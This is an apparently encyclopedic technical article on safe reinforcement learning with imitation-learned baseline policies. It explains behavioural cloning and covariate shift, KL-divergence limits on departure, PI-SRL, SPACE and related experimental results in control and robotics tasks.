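# Imitation-learned baseline policies in safe reinforcement learning

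## What a baseline policy is and why an agent would be held to one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. The agent acts according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep the agent from doing damage, both while it learns and afterwards. In one approach, engineers record someone who already does the task acceptably, train a policy to imitate the recordings, and then train the agent while limiting or penalizing its departures from that policy. The policy trained on the recordings is called the baseline policy, or sometimes the base, reference, anchor or prior policy.

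### Why trial and error can do harm

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel describe a robot helicopter that has just learned an aerobatic manoeuvre by watching an expert. It has seen only a few flights, so its model of how the machine responds is inaccurate, and the expert may not have flown the manoeuvre optimally. To improve, the helicopter has to try variations, some of which may lead to a crash and expensive repairs. Since nobody can rule out every accident, they settle for a low probability of crashing.

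Exploration means trying actions that do not look best on present information because their results will teach the agent something. The simplest method picks a random action some of the time, regardless of how bad the outcome could be. In a video game, the worst outcome is a lost score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random exploration, because following a bad plan consistently for many steps may do more damage than scattered random actions. For example, a helicopter may recover from a moment of random control inputs but may crash if the agent holds it in a dive to see what happens.

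In practice, engineers often write safety rules by hand. They might program a helicopter to override its learned policy and spin its propellers to gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues note that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. The list of possible failures is probably too long to write for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

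One alternative in the same paper is to use demonstrations. An agent that has seen near-optimal behaviour has less need to search for it. Where further learning is still necessary, the demonstrations could supply a baseline policy, so that "exploration away from the baseline policy can be limited in magnitude". The proposal is one sentence in a long survey, with no experiment to support it. It leaves open how to build a reliable baseline from recordings, how to measure a departure from it, and how large a departure is safe. The idea is still appealing because demonstrations can contain a good deal of caution that nobody wrote down, such as how much height a pilot keeps over trees or how hard the pilot banks in a gust. An agent held near a policy copied from the pilot would inherit that caution, along with the pilot's bad habits.

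### Copying the demonstrator

The demonstrator is the person or controller whose behaviour the engineers record. The simplest way to turn the recordings into a policy is behavioural cloning. It uses supervised learning, which means learning to predict the right answer from labelled examples. Each recorded moment becomes one example, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the answer.

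However, a policy's actions affect which situations it meets next. During training, the situations come from the demonstrator's flights, but during use they come from the copy's own. Once the copy makes a mistake, it may reach a situation missing from the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. This problem is called covariate shift. For example, a pilot who never lets the helicopter's tail swing wide provides no demonstration of how to bring it back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw a clear case in Super Mario Bros. Their demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle and stayed there because no demonstration included getting unstuck.

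Small error rates add up quickly. If the cloned policy has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error while flying 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At five control decisions a second, the rate Ross and colleagues used in their games, 100 steps take 20 seconds.

How much this matters depends on what follows the first error. If the policy recovers at once each time, the expected number of bad steps in 100 is one. If the first error leads to unfamiliar situations in which every later action is also wrong, the expected number is about 37. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound on this effect. Let T be the number of steps in an episode (one complete run of the task), let ε be the probability that the copy makes an error in the situations the demonstrator visits, and let each step cost between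 0 and 1. Then

total cost of the copy ≤ total cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The bound has one factor of T because an error can happen at any of T steps, and another because each error can spoil up to T steps after it. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, a 100-step flight has about 4.9 bad steps on average and a 200-step flight has about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. Ross and colleagues add that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow at this rate.

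Their own remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on the situations its own actions lead to. The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the current policy acts, the demonstrator labels every situation it reached with the action the demonstrator would have taken, and the algorithm trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. With ε now measured in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one mistake is fatal, and the bound then grows with T² again.

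Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Cloning did not improve as they added more of the human player's laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Using DAgger on a real helicopter carries a risk that is absent in the game, since the half-trained policy has to do some of the flying. The algorithm can reduce this risk by giving the demonstrator the controls part of the time in the early rounds.

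Later theory has complicated the comparison between the two methods. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, the performance gap between learner and demonstrator can grow with the square of the episode length under any algorithm, even one that can question the demonstrator as it learns. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that cloning performs better than its reputation suggests. They trained it with the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, and bounded its behaviour over whole episodes instead of step by step. The gap grows only in proportion to the episode length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner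 uses a single rule for every step, flexible enough to represent the demonstrator. For demonstrators whose actions vary, as human pilots' do, they show that growth with the square is unavoidable in general, though a condition much like recoverability removes it.

### Measuring a departure from the baseline

A limit on departure needs a unit, and the usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

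KL(P‖Q) = sum over actions a of P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)].

For each action, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities and weights it by the action's probability under P. The sum over all actions is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give the sum in nats.

A helicopter close to the ground, for example, might have two possible actions, climb and dive. The baseline policy climbs with probability 0.99 and dives with probability 0.01. The agent is still exploring, so it chooses each action with probability 0.5.

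- KL(agent‖baseline) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61
- KL(baseline‖agent) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

The policies are the same in both lines, but the first value is two and a half times the second. If the baseline never dives and the agent dives half the time, KL(agent‖baseline) is infinite, while KL(baseline‖agent) is 0.69. If the baseline dives half the time and the agent never does, the values are swapped. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training generative models, states that in general the divergence is infinite if the first distribution gives some probability to an outcome and the second gives none, and that outcomes with zero probability under the first contribute nothing.

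For safety, KL(agent‖baseline) is the natural choice. It heavily penalises actions that are improbable under the baseline, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also describes, and leaves the agent free to drop some of the demonstrator's habits. KL(baseline‖agent) mainly penalises the agent for giving up things the baseline does. Many papers, including *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), call KL(baseline‖agent) "forward" and KL(agent‖baseline) "reverse". Both use the cloned policy's probabilities rather than the demonstrator's. Those probabilities are unreliable in situations far from the recordings, so a small divergence there is weak evidence that the agent is acting as the demonstrator would.

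The per-step values also add up over an episode. The probability of a whole flight is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel in the ratio of the flight's probabilities under the two policies, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between whole episodes equals the expected sum of the per-step KL divergences over the situations that the agent itself visits. An average of 0.01 nats a step over 100 steps makes 1 nat. Designers can therefore set a KL budget, a limit on the agent's total divergence from the baseline policy in one episode.

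A budget limits the agent's total divergence from the baseline, but not how that divergence is distributed across steps. An agent that copies the baseline exactly for 99 steps and tosses a coin between climbing and diving on the one step near the ground uses 1.61 nats. So does an agent that departs by a harmless 0.016 nats at each of the 100 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses to compare two distributions, the probability of any event differs between them by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the agent's chance of crashing on a flight can exceed the baseline's by at most 10 percentage points. With 1.61 nats, the bound is about 90 points, which offers hardly any protection. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, so if the baseline crashes often, an agent held close to it will too.

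### Counting visits and counting harm

KL divergence compares actions, one situation at a time. To describe where those actions lead, researchers use the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) defines it as

ρ(s, a) = expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0],

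where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the helicopter dives near the ground at steps 0 and 2 of a flight and at no other time, that flight contributes 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 to the entry for diving near the ground. Some papers leave out the discount and simply count expected visits. Two policies with nearly equal action probabilities can have very different occupancy measures: a slight, steady pull to the left may bring the helicopter over trees that the pilot never crossed.

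Neither quantity separates harmless departures from dangerous ones, so the designer can add a constraint cost, a separate signal that counts unsafe events and must stay under a limit. If each dive near the ground has a cost of 1, the expected discounted total is the sum of ρ(s, a) × cost(s, a) over all situations and actions. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping this signal apart from the reward, with a threshold that a person chooses. OpenAI's accompanying release, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates why with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can still be profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

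Ray and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that someone still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. A baseline policy can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, because the demonstrator avoided them anyway. But a limit on KL divergence alone does not distinguish an unusual choice of route from an equally unusual dive at the ground. Cost functions and baseline policies fail in different cases, which is a good reason to use them together.

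### Four uses of a baseline

A baseline policy can serve as a starting point. The agent's policy begins as a copy of the baseline and then trains on the reward, which lets it skip the clumsiest stage of learning. OpenAI's example of that stage is a factory robot arm that flails at random beside human workers because it has not yet learned what to do. Amodei and colleagues, discussing side effects, similarly suggest starting from a policy known to be safe but mediocre and improving it. Nothing keeps the agent close to the baseline as it trains. If the reward favours low passes over a crowd, enough training can lead the agent to make them. This is the only one of the four uses in which the baseline is not used to constrain or judge the finished agent.

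The second use is a penalty or limit on departure. In the penalty form, common in the training of language models, the agent maximises

expected reward − β × KL(agent‖baseline),

where β sets the price of each nat. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this objective, and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a penalty on whole episodes breaks down into a charge at every step. Under a penalty, a large enough reward can pay for any finite departure. Under a strict limit it cannot, though the agent may still spend its whole allowance on something harmful.

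A baseline policy used as a fallback controller takes over only when the agent comes near danger. Amodei and colleagues describe a version called "trusted policy oversight", in which the agent has a trusted policy and a model of the environment, and may explore only through actions from which the trusted policy could recover. A helicopter, for example, may dive as long as the trusted policy can still pull out in time. This role is hard for an imitated policy, because recovery is the skill that clean demonstrations are least likely to contain.

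Finally, the baseline can be a standard of comparison. The agent may act differently from the baseline but must do no worse on some measure. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a chemical plant that already runs on a reasonably good policy, whose operators want to cut costs by trying new settings. They cannot stop production while they experiment, so the expected reward has to stay above a minimum that covers expenses. An agent that earns more reward than the baseline policy may still be more dangerous if the measure leaves out the danger.

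## Small control tasks: exploring only near demonstrated states

Researchers were using demonstrations to restrain exploration years before the 2016 proposal by Amodei and colleagues. This earlier work used control tasks with only a few measured quantities, such as a car's position and heading. In tasks this small, an agent can practise thousands of times in simulation and the experimenters can count every crash.

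### Demonstrations in place of deliberate exploration

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with demonstrations does not need to explore on purpose. They were reacting to E3, an algorithm that steers the agent towards situations it has modelled poorly, which for a helicopter include crashes, until its model is accurate everywhere it can reach.

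In their alternative, a teacher performs the task several times, and the algorithm fits a model of how the machine responds to each action. The algorithm then finds the policy that earns the most reward in the model and tries it on the real machine. If the policy earns about as much as the teacher did, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the recordings from this trial to the old ones, refits the model and tries again.

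The loop ends because each failure provides useful data. The teacher's recordings make the model accurate along the teacher's path, so it predicts the teacher's reward correctly. The algorithm then picks a policy whose predicted reward is at least as high. If that policy does clearly worse than the teacher on the real machine, the prediction was too high, which can happen only if the policy often reaches situations that the model gets wrong. The failed attempt supplies data on those situations. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with high probability, the loop comes within a chosen margin of the teacher's reward after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

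The proof assumes that the engineers already know the reward and the distribution of starting situations. It also requires either a finite number of situations or a machine whose next state is a linear function of known features and the controls, plus random noise. The teacher can be mediocre, as long as the demonstrations cover the situations that some good policy would visit. With ten situations, two actions and ten-step episodes, the proof requires roughly 16 trillion demonstrations to guarantee coming within about a tenth of the maximum reward, at 90% confidence. It explains why the loop works, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a real project needs.

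It also provides little assurance of safety, since it bounds lost reward and the number of rounds but not the number of crashes. For safety, Abbeel and Ng rely on experience from their helicopter project. The first crash happened when a human pilot deliberately explored the helicopter's limits, moving the sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of reward-maximizing policies they flew jerked the helicopter about like that. Still, a policy that looks optimal in a faulty model can crash the helicopter without exploring at all.

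### Copying a controller case by case

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, kept deliberate exploration but tried to confine it to states near the demonstrated ones. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), needs a controller that already does the task safely but not very well, which in their experiments was an automatic one. This controller is the demonstrator in the first stage and the fallback in both stages. The copy made from it is the baseline policy, which the agent then improves.

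The copy is a memory of cases, each of which pairs a situation with the action the controller took there. To choose an action, the algorithm finds the stored situation nearest to the present one. It measures nearness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the measured quantities. The risk function then has only two values:

- risk(s) = 0 if the nearest stored case is closer to s than θ
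- risk(s) = 1 otherwise

Here, s is the current state and θ is the distance threshold. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states while the controller runs. A state with risk 0 counts as known, and one with risk 1 counts as unknown.

On a simulated helicopter, a copy made by simply recording everything the controller did crashed continually, even after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases, as one would expect from covariate shift. PI-SRL instead starts with an empty memory. The copy repeats the stored action whenever it is in a known situation; otherwise the controller acts, and the algorithm stores its action as a new case. Like DAgger, this collects the demonstrator's corrections in the states that the copy's own mistakes lead to. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the resulting copy hovered without crashing. It scored about −85,100 per episode, compared with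 −78,000 for the controller, where scores closer to zero are better.

The fallback can respond to situations outside the recordings because it is the original controller, not a copy. García and Fernández assume only that its response will be safer than a random action, not that it will always be right.

### One step with numbers

In the second stage, the algorithm adds a small random change to the stored action whenever the situation is known. The change comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter.

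In the parking task, a car moves at constant speed and the agent chooses only the steering, from −1 to 1, where the extremes turn the wheels about 45 degrees. The experiments used a θ of 0.01 and, in one setting, a σ of 0.09. Suppose position and heading are scaled from 0 to 1, and a stored case has position (0.400, 0.300), heading 0.500 and steering 0.20. The car is now at (0.404, 0.303) with the same heading. Its distance to the stored case is √(0.004² + 0.003²) = 0.005, which is below θ, so the situation is known. The algorithm draws a random change of, say, +0.05 and steers at 0.25, turning the wheels about 11 degrees instead of 9.

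If the next situation is 0.012 from its nearest stored case, it counts as unknown, and the controller drives until the car is again within 0.01 of a stored case.

The algorithm learns from an episode only if its total reward comes within 5% of the best so far. It checks each changed action by adding the step's reward to the estimated value of the next situation and subtracting the estimated value of the present one. For example, if the reward is −0.1, the next situation is worth 5.0, the present one is worth 4.8, and there is no discounting, the result is +0.1. Because this is positive, the changed steering of 0.25 replaces the stored 0.20. Situations in which the controller acted become new cases, so the known region grows. When the memory is full, the algorithm deletes the cases it has used least.

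### Failures and reward in four tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter in wind, and running a simulated company against five programmed competitors. They counted it as a failure if the car collided with something, the pole fell or the cart left its track, the helicopter crashed, or the company went bankrupt.

In the parking task, the controller drove the long way round an obstacle and earned 4.75 per trial. With σ at 0, the agent never collided but learned nothing. At 0.0009, it still never collided and improved slightly, which is unsurprising because the steering already had built-in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than a hundred times as large. At 0.09, the agent found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and averaged about 6.1 per trial over 500 trials, but it collided in roughly 79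 of them. At 0.9, it collided much more often and earned less.

The helicopter results are much more encouraging. With σ at 0.0009, the agent did not crash in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each, and its score averaged about −36,000 over the whole of learning, a penalty less than half the controller's. Raising σ to 0.009 improved the average to about −15,100 but caused some crashes. A method that evolved neural networks from copies of safe controllers, and had won a 2009 helicopter competition, did slightly better at about −14,300 but crashed significantly more often.

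The other two tasks had the same pattern. The company never went bankrupt with σ at 9 or below. It earned the most at 90, with a few bankruptcies. At 900 it earned less and went bankrupt more often. In the pole task, reward was highest at 0.00009, and a tenfold increase brought more failures and less reward. More exploration raised reward up to a point, but in all four tasks the setting with PI-SRL's highest reward also caused failures.

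The useful size of the random change differed by a factor of a million between the pole task and the company task, partly because their actions have different scales. García and Fernández recommend starting with a very low σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. This search does no real damage in a simulator, but on a real helicopter it could cause the crash that the method is meant to prevent.

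### Whether distance measures danger

A distance measure is useful because it doesn't have to be learned from accidents. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive learning, another comparison method, estimates the probability of failure from experience, so the agent has to fail repeatedly first. In the helicopter task, it needed about 3,000 episodes to learn where the risk lay. In the company task, too few bankruptcies occurred for it to learn the risk.

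But the distance to the nearest case doesn't measure harm. PI-SRL assumes that every failure state lies in the unknown region, and several of García and Fernández's experiments challenge that assumption. On the pole task, the known region at first reached close to the angles and positions that count as failure. Of 243 failures at the high-risk setting, 126 came in the first 4,000 of 12,000 trials, before the agent had learned to stay near the centre. In the parking task, they tripled the steering noise after the first stage and set σ to 0, so that the algorithm added no exploration. The car still collided repeatedly. They also started the helicopter from a copied policy that crashed in nearly every episode. Its memory was full of situations close to a crash, all of which counted as known. The agent improved somewhat, with many more crashes than from a safe start, and then got stuck with a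 mediocre policy.

A familiar state can be dangerous. A pilot who lands fifty times provides fifty recordings of a helicopter half a metre above the ground. The risk value there is 0, so the agent makes its random changes at a height where a small error can break a rotor. Hovering in still air at 60 metres is harmless, but if no demonstration went above 20 metres, the risk value is 1, so the controller takes over and the agent loses a chance to learn. This second mistake is less serious than the first, which can destroy the machine.

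Even when danger does lie outside the known region, the controller may take over too late if the handover depends on a yes-or-no threshold. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticize their own PI-SRL on this point, noting that a helicopter that has just crossed the threshold may already be impossible to recover. In their newer algorithm, risk rises smoothly with distance from the known region, and the controller becomes more likely to act as risk rises. They report no failures in the hovering and company tasks and no reduction in final reward. The new algorithm addresses late handovers, but it still treats a landing helicopter as safe if the recordings contain enough landings.

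Moldovan and Abbeel define a state as dangerous if the agent cannot get back from it. In their simulated terrain, an agent can climb down any cliff but cannot climb up a steep one, so a neighbouring square may be a pit it can never leave. Their explorer enters a square only if the map revealed so far guarantees a way back. It uncovered all the terrain it could safely reach, while a standard explorer got trapped. This definition is closer to what people mean by danger, but the agent needs a model to predict the consequences of its actions, which PI-SRL does not require.

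Distance is even less informative for camera images. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, sunshine that brightens every pixel by 0.1 produces an image √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10 away from the original. A child stepping into the road, changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each, produces one only √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 away. If the threshold is high enough for the sunnier image to count as near the original, the image with the child counts as near too. García and Fernández's method assumes that nearby states call for similar actions, which is reasonable for the position and speed of a cart but plainly false for raw pixels.

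### Learning a permitted region from demonstrations

A later method drops the fallback controller and uses demonstrations only to define where the agent may go. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa record the states a demonstrator visits, without needing the actions. They estimate the probability of visiting each state at least once in an episode and exclude the least visited states. During training, an automatic emergency stop ends the episode whenever the agent leaves the permitted region, and the agent receives no further reward.

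They also worked out what the restriction can cost. If an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then

demonstrator's reward − best reward available inside the region ≤ H × (sum of the visiting probabilities of the excluded states).

For a 100-step task in which those probabilities sum to 0.02, the best policy inside the region scores at most 2 points below the demonstrator, out of a possible 100. This bound assumes the probabilities are known exactly. If they are estimated from recordings, limiting the extra error in the sum to 0.1 with 90% confidence takes about 1.3 million demonstrations for a map of 64 squares. In practice, ten demonstrations were enough to build a good region in a small game about crossing a frozen lake. Removing half the states in that game made learning much faster with little loss of final reward. On a simulated running cheetah, simple upper and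 lower limits on each measured quantity kept the agent from flipping onto its back and scooting along, and policies trained with these limits ran better than those trained without them.

These are mainly results about learning speed. The stop acts only after the agent has left the region, which is acceptable for a simulated cheetah but would not help a helicopter unless something could then land it. For large inputs such as images, Ainsworth and colleagues suggest replacing the explicit region with an anomaly detector. One option is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs, which usually does badly on inputs unlike its training data. Richter and Roy had already used one to decide when a robot should revert to a safe policy. Such a detector could learn to disregard a change in sunlight, but it still responds to novelty, so if it learned from a pilot who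 always flew just above the treetops, it would reconstruct the treetops accurately and raise no alarm there.

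## Learning from a baseline that itself breaks the safety limits

García and Fernández needed a demonstrator that already did the task safely. But skilled people often break the rules that engineers want an agent to keep. An expert driver, for example, may brake too hard for a passenger's comfort. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, dropped the assumption that the baseline policy is safe. Their algorithm, SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), learns skill from the baseline and uses a separate constraint cost to define safety.

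### Three steps in each round

SPACE looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under two limits:

- expected total constraint cost in an episode ≤ h_C
- expected total KL(agent‖baseline) in an episode ≤ h_D

The designers fix h_C, and the algorithm adjusts the second limit, a KL budget, during training. In each round, the agent acts to collect data, and the algorithm then updates the policy in three steps.

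1. It takes a small step that improves the reward, staying close to the current policy so that the new data still describe the result.
2. If the new policy is over the KL budget, it moves to the nearest policy within the budget.
3. If the policy is now over the cost limit, it moves to the nearest policy within that limit.

Projection means moving to the nearest member of a permitted set. Suppose a policy consists only of a car's speed, the reward rises with speed, and the cost limit is 50 km/h. The baseline comes from a reckless driver who drives at 80, and the agent may differ from it by at most 20, so the second step permits speeds from 60 to 100. The agent currently drives at 45. The first step raises its speed to 53, and the second raises it to 60. The third lowers it to 50, overriding the baseline because the cost limit is applied last.

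### How far from the baseline

In this example, no speed satisfies both limits, so the second and third steps would work against each other in every round. SPACE avoids this by starting with a small KL budget and enlarging it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous round. The new budget is

new h_D = old h_D + v × (current cost − h_C)²,

where v is a constant that Yang and colleagues set to 10. In their car-racing task, the limit was five uses of the brake and the budget started at 5 nats. If the agent brakes six times, and that is more than in the round before, the budget rises to 15. At eight times, it would rise to 95. The budget never shrinks, though the agent may use less than all of it.

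Even SPACE's starting KL budget of 5 nats is too large to guarantee safety, because at that size Pinsker's inequality doesn't limit how far the learned policy can differ from the baseline. The budget therefore only guides learning, and any protection has to come from the cost limit.

A larger budget helps with both reckless and cautious baselines, for opposite reasons. If every policy is a point on a map, the policies that meet the cost limit lie inside a border, and those the budget permits lie inside a circle around the baseline. A reckless baseline lies outside the border, so its circle contains no safe policy until it grows enough to cross the border. In the speed example, the permitted difference must reach 30 before a driver who does 80 is useful to an agent limited to 50.

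A cautious baseline stays well within the safety limit. If the speed limit is 50, the baseline drives at 20, and the agent's speed may differ from the baseline's by at most 10, every permitted speed is legal, but the agent can't go faster than 30. Increasing the allowed difference to 30 lets it reach 50, the best legal speed.

To save computation, the working version of SPACE calculates the second and third corrections from the same policy, the one produced by the first step, and adds them together. With a reckless baseline, this shortcut can leave the agent over the limit. In the speed example, the agent is at 53 after the first step. The correction towards the baseline is +7 and the correction towards the limit is −3, so the agent ends at 57, which is over the limit. Since the cost has risen, the KL budget then grows, and the baseline's pull weakens in later rounds. With the shortcut, the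 third step doesn't guarantee that every round meets the constraint, although Yang and colleagues present it as doing so. They acknowledge in their appendix that the agent still breaks the cost limit while it learns.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that SPACE converges for a simplified version of the problem. They treat the policies within the cost limit and the policies near the baseline as two overlapping, bounded sets. Both sets must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The reward must also change smoothly with the policy's parameters.

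Under these assumptions, the algorithm comes within ε of a stationary point in a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε may take four times as many rounds. At a stationary point, no small permitted change improves the reward, but a very different policy might still do much better. The guaranteed improvement per round is larger when the two sets are smaller, which is a reason to start with a small KL budget.

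For neural networks, neither set is generally convex. Yang and colleagues call their assumption about bounded size too strong in practice. They also give no guarantee that the KL budget will grow enough to include the best safe policy. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not bound the number of violations during training.

### Five tasks, one human demonstrator

All five tasks were simulations. In gather and circle, the agent controlled either a simple moving point or a four-legged robot called an ant.

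| Task | Reward for | Constraint cost counts | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | collecting green apples | red apples collected | 0.5 (point), 0.2 (ant) |
| Circle | moving fast around a wide circle | steps outside a narrower safe area | 5 |
| Grid | fast traffic through a grid of traffic lights | lights that stay red for over 7 seconds | 0 |
| Bottleneck | many vehicles getting through a merge | human drivers stuck below 5 m/s for over 10 seconds | 0 |
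| Car racing | covering the track quickly | uses of the brake | 5 |

Only the car-racing baseline came from a person, who played the game for 20 minutes with instructions to stay in the lane but didn't know about the limit on braking. Yang and colleagues then trained a policy on the recordings with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike pure behavioural cloning, uses the recorded rewards as well as the actions. The other baselines were agents they had trained beforehand with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm.

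The experiments compared SPACE with five other methods. PCPO, an earlier algorithm from the same researchers, improves the reward and projects the policy onto the cost limit but uses no baseline. The other four add a penalty for departing from the baseline, either to PCPO or to a related algorithm called CPO. The penalty's weight stays fixed in two of them and fades during training in the other two.

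In car racing, the human baseline earned a reward of only about 5. The SPACE agent moved towards the baseline policy at first and away from it later. When it reached a reward of 40, it had committed about a third as many violations as PCPO had at the same reward. The methods with a fixed penalty stayed close to the poor human policy, which lowered their rewards. Yang and colleagues also tried imitating the baseline first and then training on the reward alone. This eventually earned as much as SPACE, but it learned more slowly and broke the limit more often.

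SPACE earned at least 10% more reward than the best comparison method in both car racing and the bottleneck task. But the bottleneck baseline came from an agent trained with PCPO, so SPACE benefited from an earlier round of training that PCPO lacked. In the grid task, SPACE ended with less reward than the comparison methods, but none of them found a policy within the limit. The grid baseline also broke the limit, yet staying near that baseline helped SPACE meet the limit sooner.

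The direct test of cautious and reckless baselines used the gather and circle tasks, where SPACE met the cost limit with both. Reward rose faster with the reckless baseline early on and with the cautious one later. In the ant circle task, letting the KL budget grow produced 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed, but it made no difference in the point gather task.

Yang and colleagues report that SPACE had 10 times fewer violations and 40% higher reward than the comparison methods, averaged over the tasks. But the advantage varied across tasks. They acknowledge in their appendix that the methods with a fading penalty matched or slightly beat SPACE on the point and ant tasks, in both reward and cost. The advantage is clearer in the harder traffic and racing tasks, though with only five runs of each.

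### Reversing the roles

SPACE optimizes for reward and uses the baseline as a guide. *Reward-Constrained Behavior Cloning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead trains an agent to copy the demonstrations as closely as it can while keeping its expected reward above a minimum. During training, a weight λ sets the balance between the two. Reward gets λ/(λ + 1) of the total weight and imitation gets 1/(λ + 1), so at λ = 3 reward counts for three quarters. If the reward is too low, λ rises.

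The clearest demonstration is a 10-by-10 grid with two doors and two goals, worth 50 and 100 points. The recorded path went through the lower door to the 50-point goal. With a minimum reward of 80, the agent copied the path through the door and then turned towards the 100-point goal. At 60, it followed the path for two more steps before turning. At 40, it copied the whole path and reached the 50-point goal.

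In a racing simulator, the method also replaced a trained agent's rapid left-right steering with smoother, slightly slower driving. The demonstrations for balancing a pendulum came from another trained agent rather than a human. Wang and colleagues measured style and reward, but not safety violations. They treat every policy above the minimum reward as acceptable, so if the demonstrator drives dangerously and scores well, the method gives the agent no incentive to drive differently.

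In *Safety Correction from Baseline*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained two agents. The first, the baseline, is trained to maximize reward and ignore safety. The second imitates the first as closely as possible while keeping at least 95% of its own steps safe. This method needs no human demonstrator. They argue that in most robot tasks a safe policy resembles an unsafe one except in a few dangerous situations.

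One test used a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit and boundaries it must not cross. The reward-seeking agent broke the rules at almost all 500 steps of an episode. The safe agent averaged 1.77 violations and a reward of 898 after about 500,000 steps of experience. Three of the four comparison methods reached rewards of 915 to 944, but they needed 10 million steps and still averaged 2.15 to 2.71 violations. In a second task, a robot arm had to push a cube around an obstacle. The safe agent succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with under 30% for CPO, even when CPO began by copying the same baseline.

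The low violation count describes the finished agent. During training, the algorithm chose at random between the two agents at each step, so the reckless one acted about half the time, which would be dangerous on a real robot. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) addresses safety during training. While a pretrained robot policy continues to learn, a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the predicted risk of the learning policy's next action is too high.

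### Violations in newer robot policies

The two limits in SPACE also appear in methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common formulation that limits both expected cost and divergence from the recorded behaviour, where the recordings include both safe and unsafe episodes.

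Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, can succeed at tasks while behaving unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that fifteen policies with success rates above 90% on simulated tabletop tasks still did something unsafe, such as pressing too hard or knocking into nearby objects, in 18–28% of episodes.

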